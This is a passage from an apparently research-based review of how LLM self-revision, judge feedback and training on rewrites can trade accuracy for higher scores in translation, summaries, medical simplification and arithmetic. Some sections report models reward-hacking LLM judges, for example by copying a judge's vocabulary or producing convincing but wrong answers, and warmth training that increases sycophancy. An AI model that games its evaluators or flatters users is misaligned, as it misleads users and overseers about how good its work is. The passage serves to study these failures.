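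A fresh copy of the judge, given one essay at a time and none of the earlier conversation, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was clear when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads author and judge to misread the rubric in the same way. The gap was smaller for GPT-4, and human scores for its later drafts were rising. Both models are now several generations old, so these results are weak evidence of how large the effect is in current systems.

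Results from newer tests are mixed. In *Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026), models drafted patent applications and revised them over four rounds. One set-up's average score rose from 5.43 to 6.71 out of 10 with feedback from an LLM judge, and to 6.33 with just a plain request to improve the draft. A patent attorney then scored 22 drafts on the same criteria. The judge's overall scores were on average 1.85 points higher than the attorney's, but the two ranked the drafts in a broadly similar way (correlation 0.72).

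Agreement was much less even across the separate criteria. The correlation was 0.83 for the quality of the figures and 0.62 for the amount of technical disclosure, but only 0.04 for how well the application would stand up to examination and 0.10 for the strength of the claims, which define what a patent protects. The low correlation for claims may partly reflect a lack of variety in the marks, since the two sets differed by only 0.32 points on average. Even so, a higher total from this judge is decent evidence of better figures but weak evidence of stronger claims.

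*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026) tests repeated revision on a task where a program can check the result exactly. A model converted pictures of tables into web-page code, then rewrote its output seven times using a judge's list of errors. On 476 financial tables, average similarity to the correct table fell from 0.792 to 0.772. On 272 tables from other documents, the average hardly moved, but 25.7% of the tables got worse and 20.6% got better.

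When Kim removed the list of errors and just asked for an improved version, the average loss was the same, so bad feedback was not the main cause. An instruction to preserve the table's structure made severe losses rarer but did not make the tables better on average. Rewriting appears to put the sound parts of a text at risk along with the faulty ones, and in code the damage can include new security flaws. Picking the best of the eight outputs for each table would have raised the average by 0.019 on the financial tables, but picking the judge's favourite lowered it.

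Repeated revision against a fixed judge does not always lead to reward hacking. The best evidence for this is a preregistered test (the researchers fixed its plan in advance) in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026). It put 40 items through six rounds of revision with a judge's feedback. Scores rose by 0.30 standard deviations, and the gain remained when the judge rescored the results. Scores from judges in another model family showed no sign that the revisions had merely exploited one judge's quirks.

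But different judges can miss the same errors. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained small models on school mathematics problems, using their own verdicts as the reward and suppressing step-by-step reasoning. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. A strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the manufactured errors. Training against a judge with no answer key is harsher than six rounds of editing, but the result shows that a second model's approval can't replace a check of the facts.

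Some of the apparent progress in a loop is also luck. If ten versions are equally good and a judge's marks are typically off by 0.5 points, the version with the top mark will look about 0.77 points better than it is. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured this effect in loops that rewrite a model's instructions and found larger gains on the examples used for selection than on new ones.

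An edit to a system's instructions affects every answer that follows, not just one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a defect-finding system whose explanations had to satisfy an LLM judge. One change to the system's prompt raised the judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by getting the system to copy the judge's vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

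### Revised answers as training data

Developers also train models on edited text. Constitutional AI, for instance, trains a model on its own revised answers. If the revisions make the answers worse in some way, the model can learn to repeat that flaw.

One way to use a revision is to pair it with its draft and label the revision as the winner. Suppose a simple reward model scores a text as $\sum_i v_i a_i$, where $a_i$ is the text's mark for attribute $i$ and $v_i$ is a weight the model has to learn. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, a training step of size $\alpha$ on one pair changes each weight by

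$$\alpha\,(1-P)\,\Delta_i$$

where $P$ is the probability the model currently gives to the revision winning and $\Delta_i$ is the attribute change. Take the ibuprofen edit, which changed honesty by −3, perceived helpfulness by +3, safety by −2 and style by +4. If all the weights start at zero, $P$ is one half. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the new weights are −0.15 for honesty, +0.15 for helpfulness, −0.10 for safety and +0.20 for style. The label said only that the revision was better, but the reward model now gives a lower score to an answer that is more honest and otherwise the same.

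If the data also include revisions that won because they were more honest, the model can learn to credit the ibuprofen answer's style rather than its missing warning. The risk that it credits the omission is greatest when one editor makes the same kind of cut in most revisions, and when a program labels every revision as the winner without anyone comparing it with the draft, because the data then contain few counterexamples.

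A developer can also leave out the drafts and fine-tune a model on the revisions alone, training it to reproduce them word by word. The model then learns everything the revisions have in common, so if they routinely leave out certain caveats, it learns to leave them out too.

### Training on warmer rewrites

The best-known test of this kind is *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026). The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 of the chatbot's answers in a warmer tone. According to the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they instructed GPT-4o to be empathetic and reassuring, like a trusted friend, and to keep every factual detail unchanged. They compared 50 random rewrites with the originals, then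 fine-tuned five models on the full set.

All five made more mistakes afterwards. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, but it grew to 11.9 when the user's message expressed sadness and to 11 when the user stated a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after asking for the capital of France.

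Standard tests would have missed most of this. Scores for general knowledge and school mathematics stayed about the same, except that the smallest model, Llama-8b, lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The models also refused harmful requests about as often as before.

The rewrites were supposed to keep the facts, so it is unclear where the errors came from. Some rewrites may have lost accuracy. Even if all 50 checked messages were perfect, up to about 6% of the full set could have had faults. The model may also have learned other habits along with the warm tone, because people who want to seem kind in writing often soften hard truths or avoid contradiction. If so, an edit that is harmless in itself can still teach a model something harmful.

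Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether fine-tuning was to blame by training three of the models on the same answers rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Instructing models to be warm, with no training, caused smaller and less consistent drops in accuracy.

### Whether warmth is to blame

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues dispute this explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026). They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters each on it. One version of the data had warm rewrites, while another kept ChatGPT's original answers. If warmth caused the errors, training on the original answers should have harmed accuracy less. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage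 points, after training on each version.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B: original / warm | Qwen3-8B: original / warm | DeepSeek-R1: original / warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
| Common misconceptions | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
| Medical questions | −2 / −3 | −3 / −4 | −10 / −9 |

The average loss is 6.3 points with the original answers and 5.9 with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute much of the decline to distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data (long, casual conversations) and the tests (short, precise questions). When they trained on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, warm answers reduced accuracy little or not at all on most of the tests.

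The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold-style control only on models with at least 32 billion parameters, while the reply used only small models. Small models may lose accuracy from almost any fine-tuning on these conversations, which would hide an effect of warmth. The controls also differ in source, since GPT-4o wrote the cold rewrites but not the original answers in the reply's control. Nobody has yet run both controls on the same models.

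Another result in the reply supports the original concern. Even with the better-matched data, warm training lowered all three models' scores on a test of honesty under pressure, by 23, 9 and 13 points. The test has only 125 questions, so the 9-point drop could be chance. When the training answers were warm only for emotional topics, and direct, firm or professional elsewhere, honesty scores fell by 8 and 6 points for two models and rose by 20 for the third. In a preliminary experiment with one model and one run, using reinforcement learning to reward empathy directly raised empathy but weakened factual recall and honesty.

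A developer who wants to train on revised answers should include both controls. Training one copy of the model on the unrevised drafts shows how much damage the drafts do without any edits, and training another on revisions in a contrasting style shows whether the particular edit makes the damage worse.

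## Edits for fluency, brevity and simplicity that cost accuracy

Ibrahim and colleagues checked only 50 of their warm rewrites against the original answers. Translations, summaries and plain-language versions are easier to check because each has a source text. In these fields "accuracy" usually means fidelity to the source.

### Translations that read better

In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had nine language models, including DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, translate long literary texts and then revise their own translations up to four times. The seven language pairs were English into Czech, German, Spanish, Japanese, Russian and Chinese, and Japanese into Chinese.

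The most reliable set-up was to translate about 2,000 words at once, then revise one segment at a time, usually a sentence, with the whole text in view. This typically changed 25–40% of the words. When the models revised the whole text at once, most changed less than 5% of the words and gained less.

An LLM judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, marked the errors in each segment as minor, major or critical, with weights $w$ of 1, 3 and 5. A text of $|D|$ tokens with $N$ errors scored

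$$s = \max\left(0,\; 100 - \frac{1000}{|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\right)$$

A text of 2,000 tokens with 20 minor errors and three major ones would score 85.5. The team also used this formula to separately score errors of accuracy (such as mistranslations and omissions), of fluency (such as grammar and spelling), and of style and terminology.

The overall score is therefore closer to 100 minus the sum of all deductions than to the average of the parts. DeepSeek-V3's first translations lost 4.3 points for accuracy, 6.6 for fluency and 3.4 for style and terminology, which left an overall score of 85.7. Under this formula, removing three minor fluency errors offsets one new major mistranslation. The judge may also underrate mistranslations. Its instructions define a major error as one that disrupts the flow and a critical error as one that hinders comprehension, and a smooth sentence with the wrong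 meaning may do neither.

The table shows how DeepSeek-V3's scores changed under six ways of revising. The first five rows are after four rounds.

| Instruction | Overall | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the translation | +3.6 | −0.2 | +2.6 | +1.2 |
| Improve the text without seeing the source | −0.8 | −3.8 | +2.0 | +0.9 |
| List the errors, then revise | +3.5 | +0.3 | +2.5 | +0.7 |
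| Fix only accuracy errors | +2.3 | +1.0 | +1.3 | 0.0 |
| Fix only fluency errors | +2.0 | +0.2 | +1.6 | +0.3 |
| Research, draft, refine, proofread | +1.4 | −0.9 | −1.3 | −0.4 |

The general request gave the largest overall gain, +3.6, but accuracy changed by only −0.2, which is too small to call a loss. Someone who saw only the overall gain might reasonably but wrongly assume that the translation had become more faithful to the original.

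Rewriting without the source did real damage, even though the prompt told the model not to change the meaning. DeepSeek-V3's overall score fell, so a rule that accepted rewrites only when that score rose would have rejected them on average. The same rule would have accepted the rewrites from Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller model, whose overall score rose by 0.7 even though its accuracy score fell by 7.7 points. Its fluency score rose by 7.0 points, and a small gain in style and terminology made the overall change positive.

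In the last row, the total rose while every part fell. This can happen because Tan and colleagues sorted errors into parts by matching keywords, and one error could count towards two parts. The deductions for the parts in this row add up to 16.9 points, but the overall deduction is only 12.9. Human annotators disagreed with the overall gain, scoring these translations 4.2 points lower than the originals overall and 3.8 lower for accuracy.

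### What professional translators found

Those annotators came from professional translation firms. They assessed more than a million translated words from four of the models without knowing which system produced each version. They classified errors under the same headings and gave each passage an overall score out of 100. The next table shows the effect of the general request to improve the translation.

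| Model | Overall error score | Overall impression | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +12.2 | +3.7 | +3.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | +4.4 | +1.3 | −2.3 | +2.2 | +4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +7.8 | +3.1 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | +5.6 | +2.0 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +6.5 |

For three of the four models, both overall scores rose while accuracy fell, so by human judgment the edits were mixed on average. The accuracy losses are small, and the paper gives no margins of error for them, so the −0.6 in particular could be noise. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, had by far the least accurate first translations, which left more mistakes for revision to fix.

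In a second human test, however, translators preferred the final version for accuracy as well as fluency. They compared DeepSeek-V3's first and final versions of about 100 passages in German and Spanish. For fluency, they preferred the final version 76.5% of the time and the first version 2% of the time. For accuracy, they preferred the final version in 50% of comparisons and the first in 15.7%, with the rest tied. The accuracy preference came almost entirely from Spanish, where translators preferred the final version in 37 of the 40 comparisons that weren't ties, against 14 of 27 in German.

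The two tests differ in languages and method, and a translator who has just read a smoother version may think it more faithful too. Together, the tests support Tan and colleagues' conclusion that the accuracy gains are "weaker and less consistent", but they don't show that refinement usually makes translations less accurate.

### Polishing or repair

Tan and colleagues argue that the models pulled the text towards the kind of writing they would naturally produce, rather than finding and fixing particular mistakes as a human editor would. On their account, the existing translation limits how far a model moves the text.

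Rewriting without the source improved DeepSeek-V3's fluency by 2.0 points, compared with 2.6 points with the source, so most of the fluency gain evidently doesn't depend on checking the source. This is probably the strongest evidence for the account.

The team also had each model revise the other's translations. The much weaker Qwen2.5-14B lowered the score of DeepSeek-V3's translations from 85.7 to 75.9 in one round, while DeepSeek-V3 raised the score of Qwen2.5-14B's from 64.8 to 83.1. Each text moved towards the reviser's own level, as the account predicts, though a weak model that repaired errors badly would also make a good translation worse.

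In another test, covering 43,631 words, a model's uncertainty about each word when translating was no better than chance at predicting which words it would later change. But a model can be confident about a mistranslation, so this doesn't rule out targeted repair either.

The last test used the probabilities that DeepSeek-V3 itself assigned to the texts. For a translation $y$ of a source $x$, the team compared

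$$s(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log p(y) \qquad\text{and}\qquad s(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log p(y \mid x)$$

$s(y)$ measures how natural the text is by itself, according to the model, and $s(y \mid x)$ measures how likely it is as a translation of the source. After four rounds of segment-by-segment revision, $s(y)$ had risen by 0.057 and $s(y \mid x)$ had fallen by 0.175. The typical probability of a token therefore rose by about 6% on the first measure and fell by about 16% on the second.

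The rise fits the account well. The fall is harder to interpret. The model wrote its first translation by choosing the most probable token at each step, so that translation was bound to score highly on $s(y \mid x)$. Almost any rewrite would score lower, even a more faithful one.

The models still did not repair translations reliably when they listed the errors first. DeepSeek-V3 listed 1,921 errors in its own translations, three times as many as the judge found, and only about 9% of them matched the judge's errors even by broad category. The judge can be wrong, but a reviser that acts on a list like this will change a lot of text in which the judge found no errors.

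The accuracy prompt limited edits to correcting mistranslations, omissions, additions and untranslated terms. It raised accuracy by 0.7 to 3.4 points for all six models with detailed results, always by more than the general prompt did. For five of the six, though, it raised the overall score by less than the general prompt did.

A developer who picked the prompt with the best overall score would usually discard the one best for accuracy. Tan and colleagues recommend the general prompt as the default, which is reasonable for fiction, where style matters a great deal, but would be a poor choice for a contract.

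### Summaries: deleting an error and a fact with it

In a translation, every sentence is supposed to survive. A summary has to leave things out, which gives an editor an easy way to remove a mistake. Yun, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *ReFeed*, score summaries on three attributes:

- *Faithfulness* is the share of the summary's sentences that are factually consistent with the source.
- *Completeness* is the share of the source's key facts that appear in the summary.
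- *Conciseness* is the share of the summary's sentences that contain a key fact.

Suppose a report has five key facts and a four-sentence summary covers four of them, one per sentence, but the last sentence gets a date wrong. The summary scores 75% for faithfulness, 80% for completeness and 100% for conciseness, an average of 85%. An editor who deletes the last sentence raises faithfulness to 100% but cuts completeness to 60%. The average rises to 86.7%, so the deletion counts as an improvement even though the reader loses a key fact. Correcting the date would have raised the average to 93.3%.

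Deleting sentences is attractive partly because two of the three scores, faithfulness and conciseness, are shares of the sentences that remain. A summary with only one sentence gets full marks on both if that sentence is correct and relevant. Lu and Jiang's summaries, which were about four tokens long, benefited from a similar weakness in scoring.

Earlier revision methods often aimed only at faithfulness. *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduces one such method, DCR ("detect, critique, refine"). A detector flags sentences that the source doesn't support, a critic explains each error and suggests a correction, and a third model makes the edits. The researchers knew that deletion was a risk and told the editing model to change as little as possible. They checked for lost content by counting edited words and reading examples,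 but neither check gives a score for missing key facts.

When Yun and colleagues measured completeness as well as faithfulness, DCR raised faithfulness by 3.2 points but lowered completeness by 3.6. ACUEval, another method aimed at faithfulness, raised it by 2.8 points and lowered completeness by 2.6. ACUEval also gained 5.5 points for conciseness, so its average score rose despite the drop in completeness. Yun and colleagues ran both methods on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with feedback from their own detector, so the original versions might do better.

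### One kind of feedback at a time, or all at once

A natural remedy is to give the editor feedback on all three attributes. Yun and colleagues compared four simple ways of giving feedback, all using Llama-3.1-8B. The first covered a single attribute. Two others covered faithfulness, completeness and conciseness in that order, one starting a new conversation for each attribute and the other continuing the same conversation. The fourth gave all the feedback in one prompt. Their own system, ReFeed, also received all the feedback at once, but they had trained it to check the feedback and reconsider its edits before answering.

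The test summaries came from nine systems and covered nine subject areas. GPT-4o judged the results.

| Feedback | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Score before revision* | *78.0* | *46.4* | *76.4* | *66.9* |
| Faithfulness only | +2.7 | −0.5 | +4.0 | +2.1 |
| Completeness only | +2.4 | +15.6 | +2.6 | +6.9 |
| Conciseness only | −1.3 | −2.2 | +9.9 | +2.2 |
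| In turn, new conversations | +0.4 | +5.1 | +8.4 | +4.7 |
| In turn, same conversation | +0.9 | +6.8 | +3.6 | +3.8 |
| All at once | +2.1 | +9.6 | +7.2 | +6.3 |
| ReFeed | +4.7 | +13.6 | +7.0 | +8.4 |

Conciseness feedback had the most clearly mixed effects. It raised the average by 2.2 points but lowered completeness by the same amount. It also lowered faithfulness, and faithfulness feedback slightly lowered completeness, but neither drop was statistically significant.

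Yun and colleagues conclude that focusing on one attribute compromises the others, but in their table, feedback on completeness alone improved all three attributes and gave a better average than the simple prompt with everything at once. Completeness started far lower than the other two, so it had more room to improve. Also, unlike cutting a sentence, adding a missing fact doesn't have to remove anything.

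Giving feedback on one attribute at a time worked less well because later edits can undo earlier ones. With better feedback and a new conversation for each attribute, completeness reached 63.2 when feedback on it came last, but only 55.3 when feedback on conciseness came last. Changing the order moved ReFeed's completeness score by only half a point. Someone who edits a text for accuracy and then for brevity should therefore check the accuracy again at the end.

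The results also depended on the judge. GPT-4o scored the summaries revised in new conversations higher on every attribute, with a 0.4-point gain in faithfulness. When Yun and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B to judge the same summaries, revision lowered faithfulness by 2.5 points, though it still raised the average score by 3.0. By Llama's scores, revision in the same conversation lowered faithfulness by 1.5 points and raised the average by 2.6.

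### Training on revisions that improve everything

To train ReFeed, Yun and colleagues collected about 29,000 examples, each with a document, a summary and feedback. A larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B, revised each summary with instructions to consider all the attributes together, check whether the feedback was right, and go back if fixing one problem caused another. It also had access to the best of 13 summaries of the same document.

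The team then kept only revisions that were completely faithful, scored at least 50% for both completeness and conciseness, and beat the draft on every attribute. Even with a strong model working from a good summary, only about 7,700 examples passed, or 42% of those left after the team removed badly formatted answers.

The filter excludes mixed edits from the training data when its judge detects them. It also excludes any draft that was already perfect on one attribute, because that attribute could not improve. The data therefore contain no examples of an editor preserving a perfect score while fixing something else. HelpSteer3's training data for edits had a similar gap.

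Filtering alone doesn't explain ReFeed's results. The team trained another copy of Llama on revisions that had passed the same filter but were written without the guideline or the model summary. Its combined score was slightly lower than the untrained version's. ReFeed did better when trained on the same number of examples, so the reasoning in the examples seems to matter. In one published example, the feedback wrongly marked a sentence as unnecessary, and ReFeed rejected that comment. An editor that followed it could have deleted the sentence along with its content.

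In human ratings, faithfulness rose from 77.4 to 87.3, a larger gain than GPT-4o found, and completeness rose from 42.8 to 54.2. The readers rated only 15% of the test documents, and their agreement on factual errors was moderate. Still, the result is good evidence that an editor can improve faithfulness and completeness together, so fixing errors did not have to cause the losses seen with DCR and ACUEval. Nearly half the key facts were still missing after editing.

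### Medical research in plain language

Simplifying a medical abstract can't make it more accurate, because accuracy is measured against the original. The unchanged abstract is perfectly accurate and complete but hard to read. Any simplification that introduces an error or omission is therefore a mixed edit if its overall score rises, and its seriousness depends on how much accuracy or completeness is lost.

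A writer might deliberately give up precision by replacing "nucleic acid amplification test" with "lab test" when the type of test doesn't matter to the reader. Other simplifications, such as replacing "myocardial infarction" with "heart attack", lose nothing.

*Making Knowledge Accessible* (Githinji, Melliou and colleagues, 2025) describes a persistent trade-off between readability and accuracy. The researchers had two mid-sized models simplify biomedical abstracts that human experts had also simplified. Qwen 2.5 32B produced slightly easier text than Mistral-Small 3 24B on most readability formulas. For example, Qwen scored 11.5 and Mistral 11.8 on a formula that estimates the US school grade needed to read a text. But Qwen's versions were less close in meaning to the originals, scoring 0.89 on BERTScore, against 0.91 for both Mistral and the experts.

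This is weak evidence that simplifying the abstracts made them less accurate. Nobody checked the simplified versions for errors, and a lower similarity score can result from a good explanation in new words as well as from a mistake. The experts also matched Mistral's similarity score while using far more familiar vocabulary than either model, according to a formula based on a list of common words.

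The instructions may have done more harm than the similarity scores show. Githinji and colleagues told both models to remove details such as confidence intervals and p-values. Most patients find a confidence interval hard to understand, but it shows how uncertain a result is. If a model deletes it without replacing it, "may reduce the risk by anything from 2% to 40%" can become "reduces the risk by 20%". The second version is easier to read but overstates what the researchers know.

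In *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track*, Ondov, Xia and colleagues (2025) report on a competition held in 2023 and 2024 to rewrite abstracts for the public, sentence by sentence. In 2023, expert judges assessed the most important sentences of 40 abstracts. The organisers' baseline system scored 97.7 for accuracy, including completeness, while four human-written versions averaged 96.2. For simplicity, the system scored 91.5 and the human versions 93.6.

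In 2024, experts judged 19 systems on 400 abstracts. They gave every sentence one of three marks for each of four attributes, and the organisers converted these marks to a scale from 0 to 100. The final score was the unweighted average of the four attribute scores.

| System | Accuracy | Completeness | Simplicity | Brevity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UM_2 | 93.1 | 81.2 | 92.3 | 87.6 | 88.5 |
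| um_fhs_2 | 94.5 | 85.9 | 89.1 | 79.3 | 87.2 |
| UAmsterdam_2 | 97.7 | 94.7 | 48.8 | 69.1 | 77.6 |
| Yseop_2 | 84.2 | 71.3 | 45.0 | 41.8 | 60.6 |

UM_2 had the best average score but was joint ninth for accuracy and sixteenth for completeness. UAmsterdam_2 ranked first for both accuracy and completeness but was among the worst for simplicity. If accuracy and completeness had each counted twice as much as each of the other two measures, um_fhs_2 would have narrowly overtaken UM_2.

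On a three-mark scale, an accuracy score of 93.1 means that between 7% and 14% of sentences fell short of full marks. That is roughly one sentence with at least a minor inaccuracy in a ten-sentence abstract. For UAmsterdam_2, the range is about 2% to 5%.

The competition results suggest that simpler text doesn't have to be much less accurate. Three of the four systems in the table scored above 93 for accuracy, and their simplicity scores ranged from 49 to 92. The least accurate of the four was also the hardest to read. Ondov and colleagues also found no strong conflict between accuracy and simplicity across individual abstracts. But that comparison mixes strong and weak systems, and a strong system tends to do better on both measures, so it can't show what would happen if one system simplified the same abstract further.

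The remaining errors included substantial, convincing falsehoods, which systems sometimes invented even when they had only one sentence to rewrite. Ondov and colleagues warn that such errors become more dangerous as readers learn to trust a system that is usually right. They advise choosing a system that writes more accurately over one that writes more simply, which in this competition would have meant rejecting the winner.

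## Revisions that turn correct answers into wrong ones

The answer to an arithmetic problem is either right or wrong, unlike a plain-language summary, which can be slightly inaccurate. Comparing arithmetic answers before and after a revision therefore shows exactly which ones it corrected and which it spoiled. The results are usually reported as a single score, accuracy, which is the share of answers that are right. Accuracy can rise even when the revision made some right answers wrong.

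### The harm rate and the recovery rate

A revised answer can go through one of four transitions:

- *Right to right*: the revision keeps a correct answer.
- *Right to wrong*: the revision spoils a correct answer. This is a harmful flip.
- *Wrong to right*: the revision corrects a mistake.
- *Wrong to wrong*: the answer is still wrong, whether or not it changed.

The harm rate $h$ is the share of initially right answers that become wrong. The recovery rate $r$ is the share of initially wrong answers that become right. If a share $a$ of the answers is right at first, $a(1-h)$ survive the revision. The other $1-a$ are wrong, and the revision corrects $(1-a)r$ of them. Accuracy after revision is therefore

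$$a' = a(1-h) + (1-a)\,r$$

Suppose a reviser has a harm rate of 5% and a recovery rate of 30%. If a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, the reviser spoils 2.5 answers on average and corrects 15, so accuracy rises to 62.5%. If the model gets 90 right, the reviser spoils 4.5 and corrects only 3, so accuracy falls to 88.5%. Gains and losses cancel out when $ah = (1-a)r$, which gives the break-even accuracy

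$$a^* = \frac{r}{r+h} = \frac{0.30}{0.35} \approx 86\%$$

The same reviser can help a weak model and hurt a strong one because the strong model has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to make wrong. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) shows that revision improves accuracy only if the recovery rate (the share of wrong answers corrected) is more than $a/(1-a)$ times the harm rate (the share of right answers made wrong), where $a$ is the accuracy before revision. This multiplier rises from 3 at 75% accuracy to 19 at 95%. At 95%, a harm rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%, lowers accuracy even if the reviser corrects every mistake. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, use the same inequality to decide when to run another round.

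If both rates stay constant, repeated revision moves accuracy towards the break-even point from either side. After $t$ rounds it is

$$a_t = a^* - (1-h-r)^t\,(a^* - a_0)$$

In the example, a model that starts at 50% reaches 62.5%, 70.6% and then 75.9%, while one that starts at 90% falls towards 86%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues derive a formula of this form in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. Real rates probably change between rounds, because the mistakes left after the first round tend to be the hard ones.

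### The 2023 finding

Early reports that models could correct their own reasoning often depended on outside help. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that some experiments used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. Those experiments never revised a correct answer, so they could not turn one into a wrong answer. With the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without it, accuracy fell to 74.7% after two rounds of revision.

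All four models in the study ended below their starting accuracy on every test they took. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on GSM8K, and Llama-2 from 62.0% to 36.5%. Some of the largest drops came on multiple-choice common-sense questions, where GPT-3.5 went from 75.8% to 38.1% in one round. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options on this test often look relevant, so a request to find problems pushes the model towards one of them. The wording of the request also mattered. When they asked GPT-4-Turbo simply to verify its answer and explain, it lost only half a percentage point on each test.

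Huang and colleagues also found that some of the improvement credited to revision came from better instructions. In a writing task from the Self-Refine paper, revision raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0 with the original prompts. When they put the full requirements in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

The study reported accuracies before and after revision, which aren't enough to determine the harm and recovery rates. Reitich calculated the possible range of each for GPT-4's first round on GSM8K, when its score fell from 191 to 183 out of 200. Only nine answers were wrong at first, so the model must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones. Its harm rate was therefore between 4% and 9%, but its recovery rate could have been anything from 0% to 100%.

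The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* found no earlier work in which models successfully corrected their mistakes on general tasks using only feedback they had generated from a prompt. It found that self-correction worked better with reliable outside feedback, large-scale training for correction, or tasks unusually well suited to it, such as those whose answers split into parts.

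### Where revision helps

More recent studies often report all four transitions. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 publicly downloadable models on GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) and Corr2Cause (questions about whether correlations support a causal claim). Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test, including 20 of the 28 on BoolQ. The table shows four of the combinations, with break-even points calculated from the counts.

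| Model and test | Accuracy before | Harm rate | Recovery rate | Break-even | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | 65% | 43.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | 87% | 88.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 4.2% | 48.1% | 92% | 86.1% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 1.4% | 20.7% | 94% | 87.6% |

The two Llama models had the same recovery rate. The smaller one turned its right answers into wrong ones at more than three times the larger one's rate, but it still gained 25.5 points because it had few right answers to lose. The larger one started above its break-even point and lost a point. The smaller model's first-attempt accuracy of 17.4% is far below what it usually scores on GSM8K when it can write out its working, so the large gain probably reflects a poor first attempt.

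Zhang also gave 11 models five instructions for revising the same BoolQ answers, ranging from strong encouragement to keep the answer to strong encouragement to switch. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it the least. The more forceful instructions to switch added more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

Choosing which answers to revise can help. Zhang trained a classifier to make this choice from the first answer alone. Revising every answer cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ from 80.8% to 72.3%, but with the classifier it reached 86.0%. On Corr2Cause, however, Qwen3-Coder-30B scored 56.1% with the classifier and 83.7% when it revised every answer. These results are exploratory, since Zhang could not confirm for every run that the tuning and test questions were separate.

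Some tasks suit revision much better than others. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models revise their own answers without outside feedback. The clearest gains came on SAT, a type of logic puzzle in which the solver sets variables to true or false so that a formula holds. A solution can be very hard to find but is easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6% without changing any right answers to wrong ones, and Gemini 3 Pro went from 97% to 100%. Even a very accurate model can gain from revision if its harm rate is close to zero.

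Harmful flips affected at most 2.1% of the SAT puzzles for any model, but up to 13.25% of the questions in two harder sets, BBEH (difficult reasoning tasks) and HLE (expert-level questions). These are shares of all questions, so they understate how often models changed correct answers to wrong ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the 13.25% rate, on multiple-choice BBEH questions, where only 35% of its first answers were right. It changed about 38% of those right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy fell by just half a point because it corrected almost as many wrong answers.

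Low starting scores can also make guessing look like correction. On HLE, DeepSeek V3.1 improved from 13.5% to 20.0% even though it changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones. If every question had five options, replacing every answer with a random guess would also give an expected score of 20%. The gain was statistically significant, but it is weak evidence that the model found its mistakes.

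Within BBEH, revision helped more on the types of task that LLM judges rated easier to check (rank correlation 0.65). Other results fit this pattern. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), models wrote programs for a logic solver, and their average accuracy rose from 54.6% to 78.0% when they could revise the programs. Claude Sonnet 4 revised its answers effectively on competition mathematics but gained only 0.8 points over five turns on Lee and colleagues' broader set of problems.

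### Finding a mistake and fixing it

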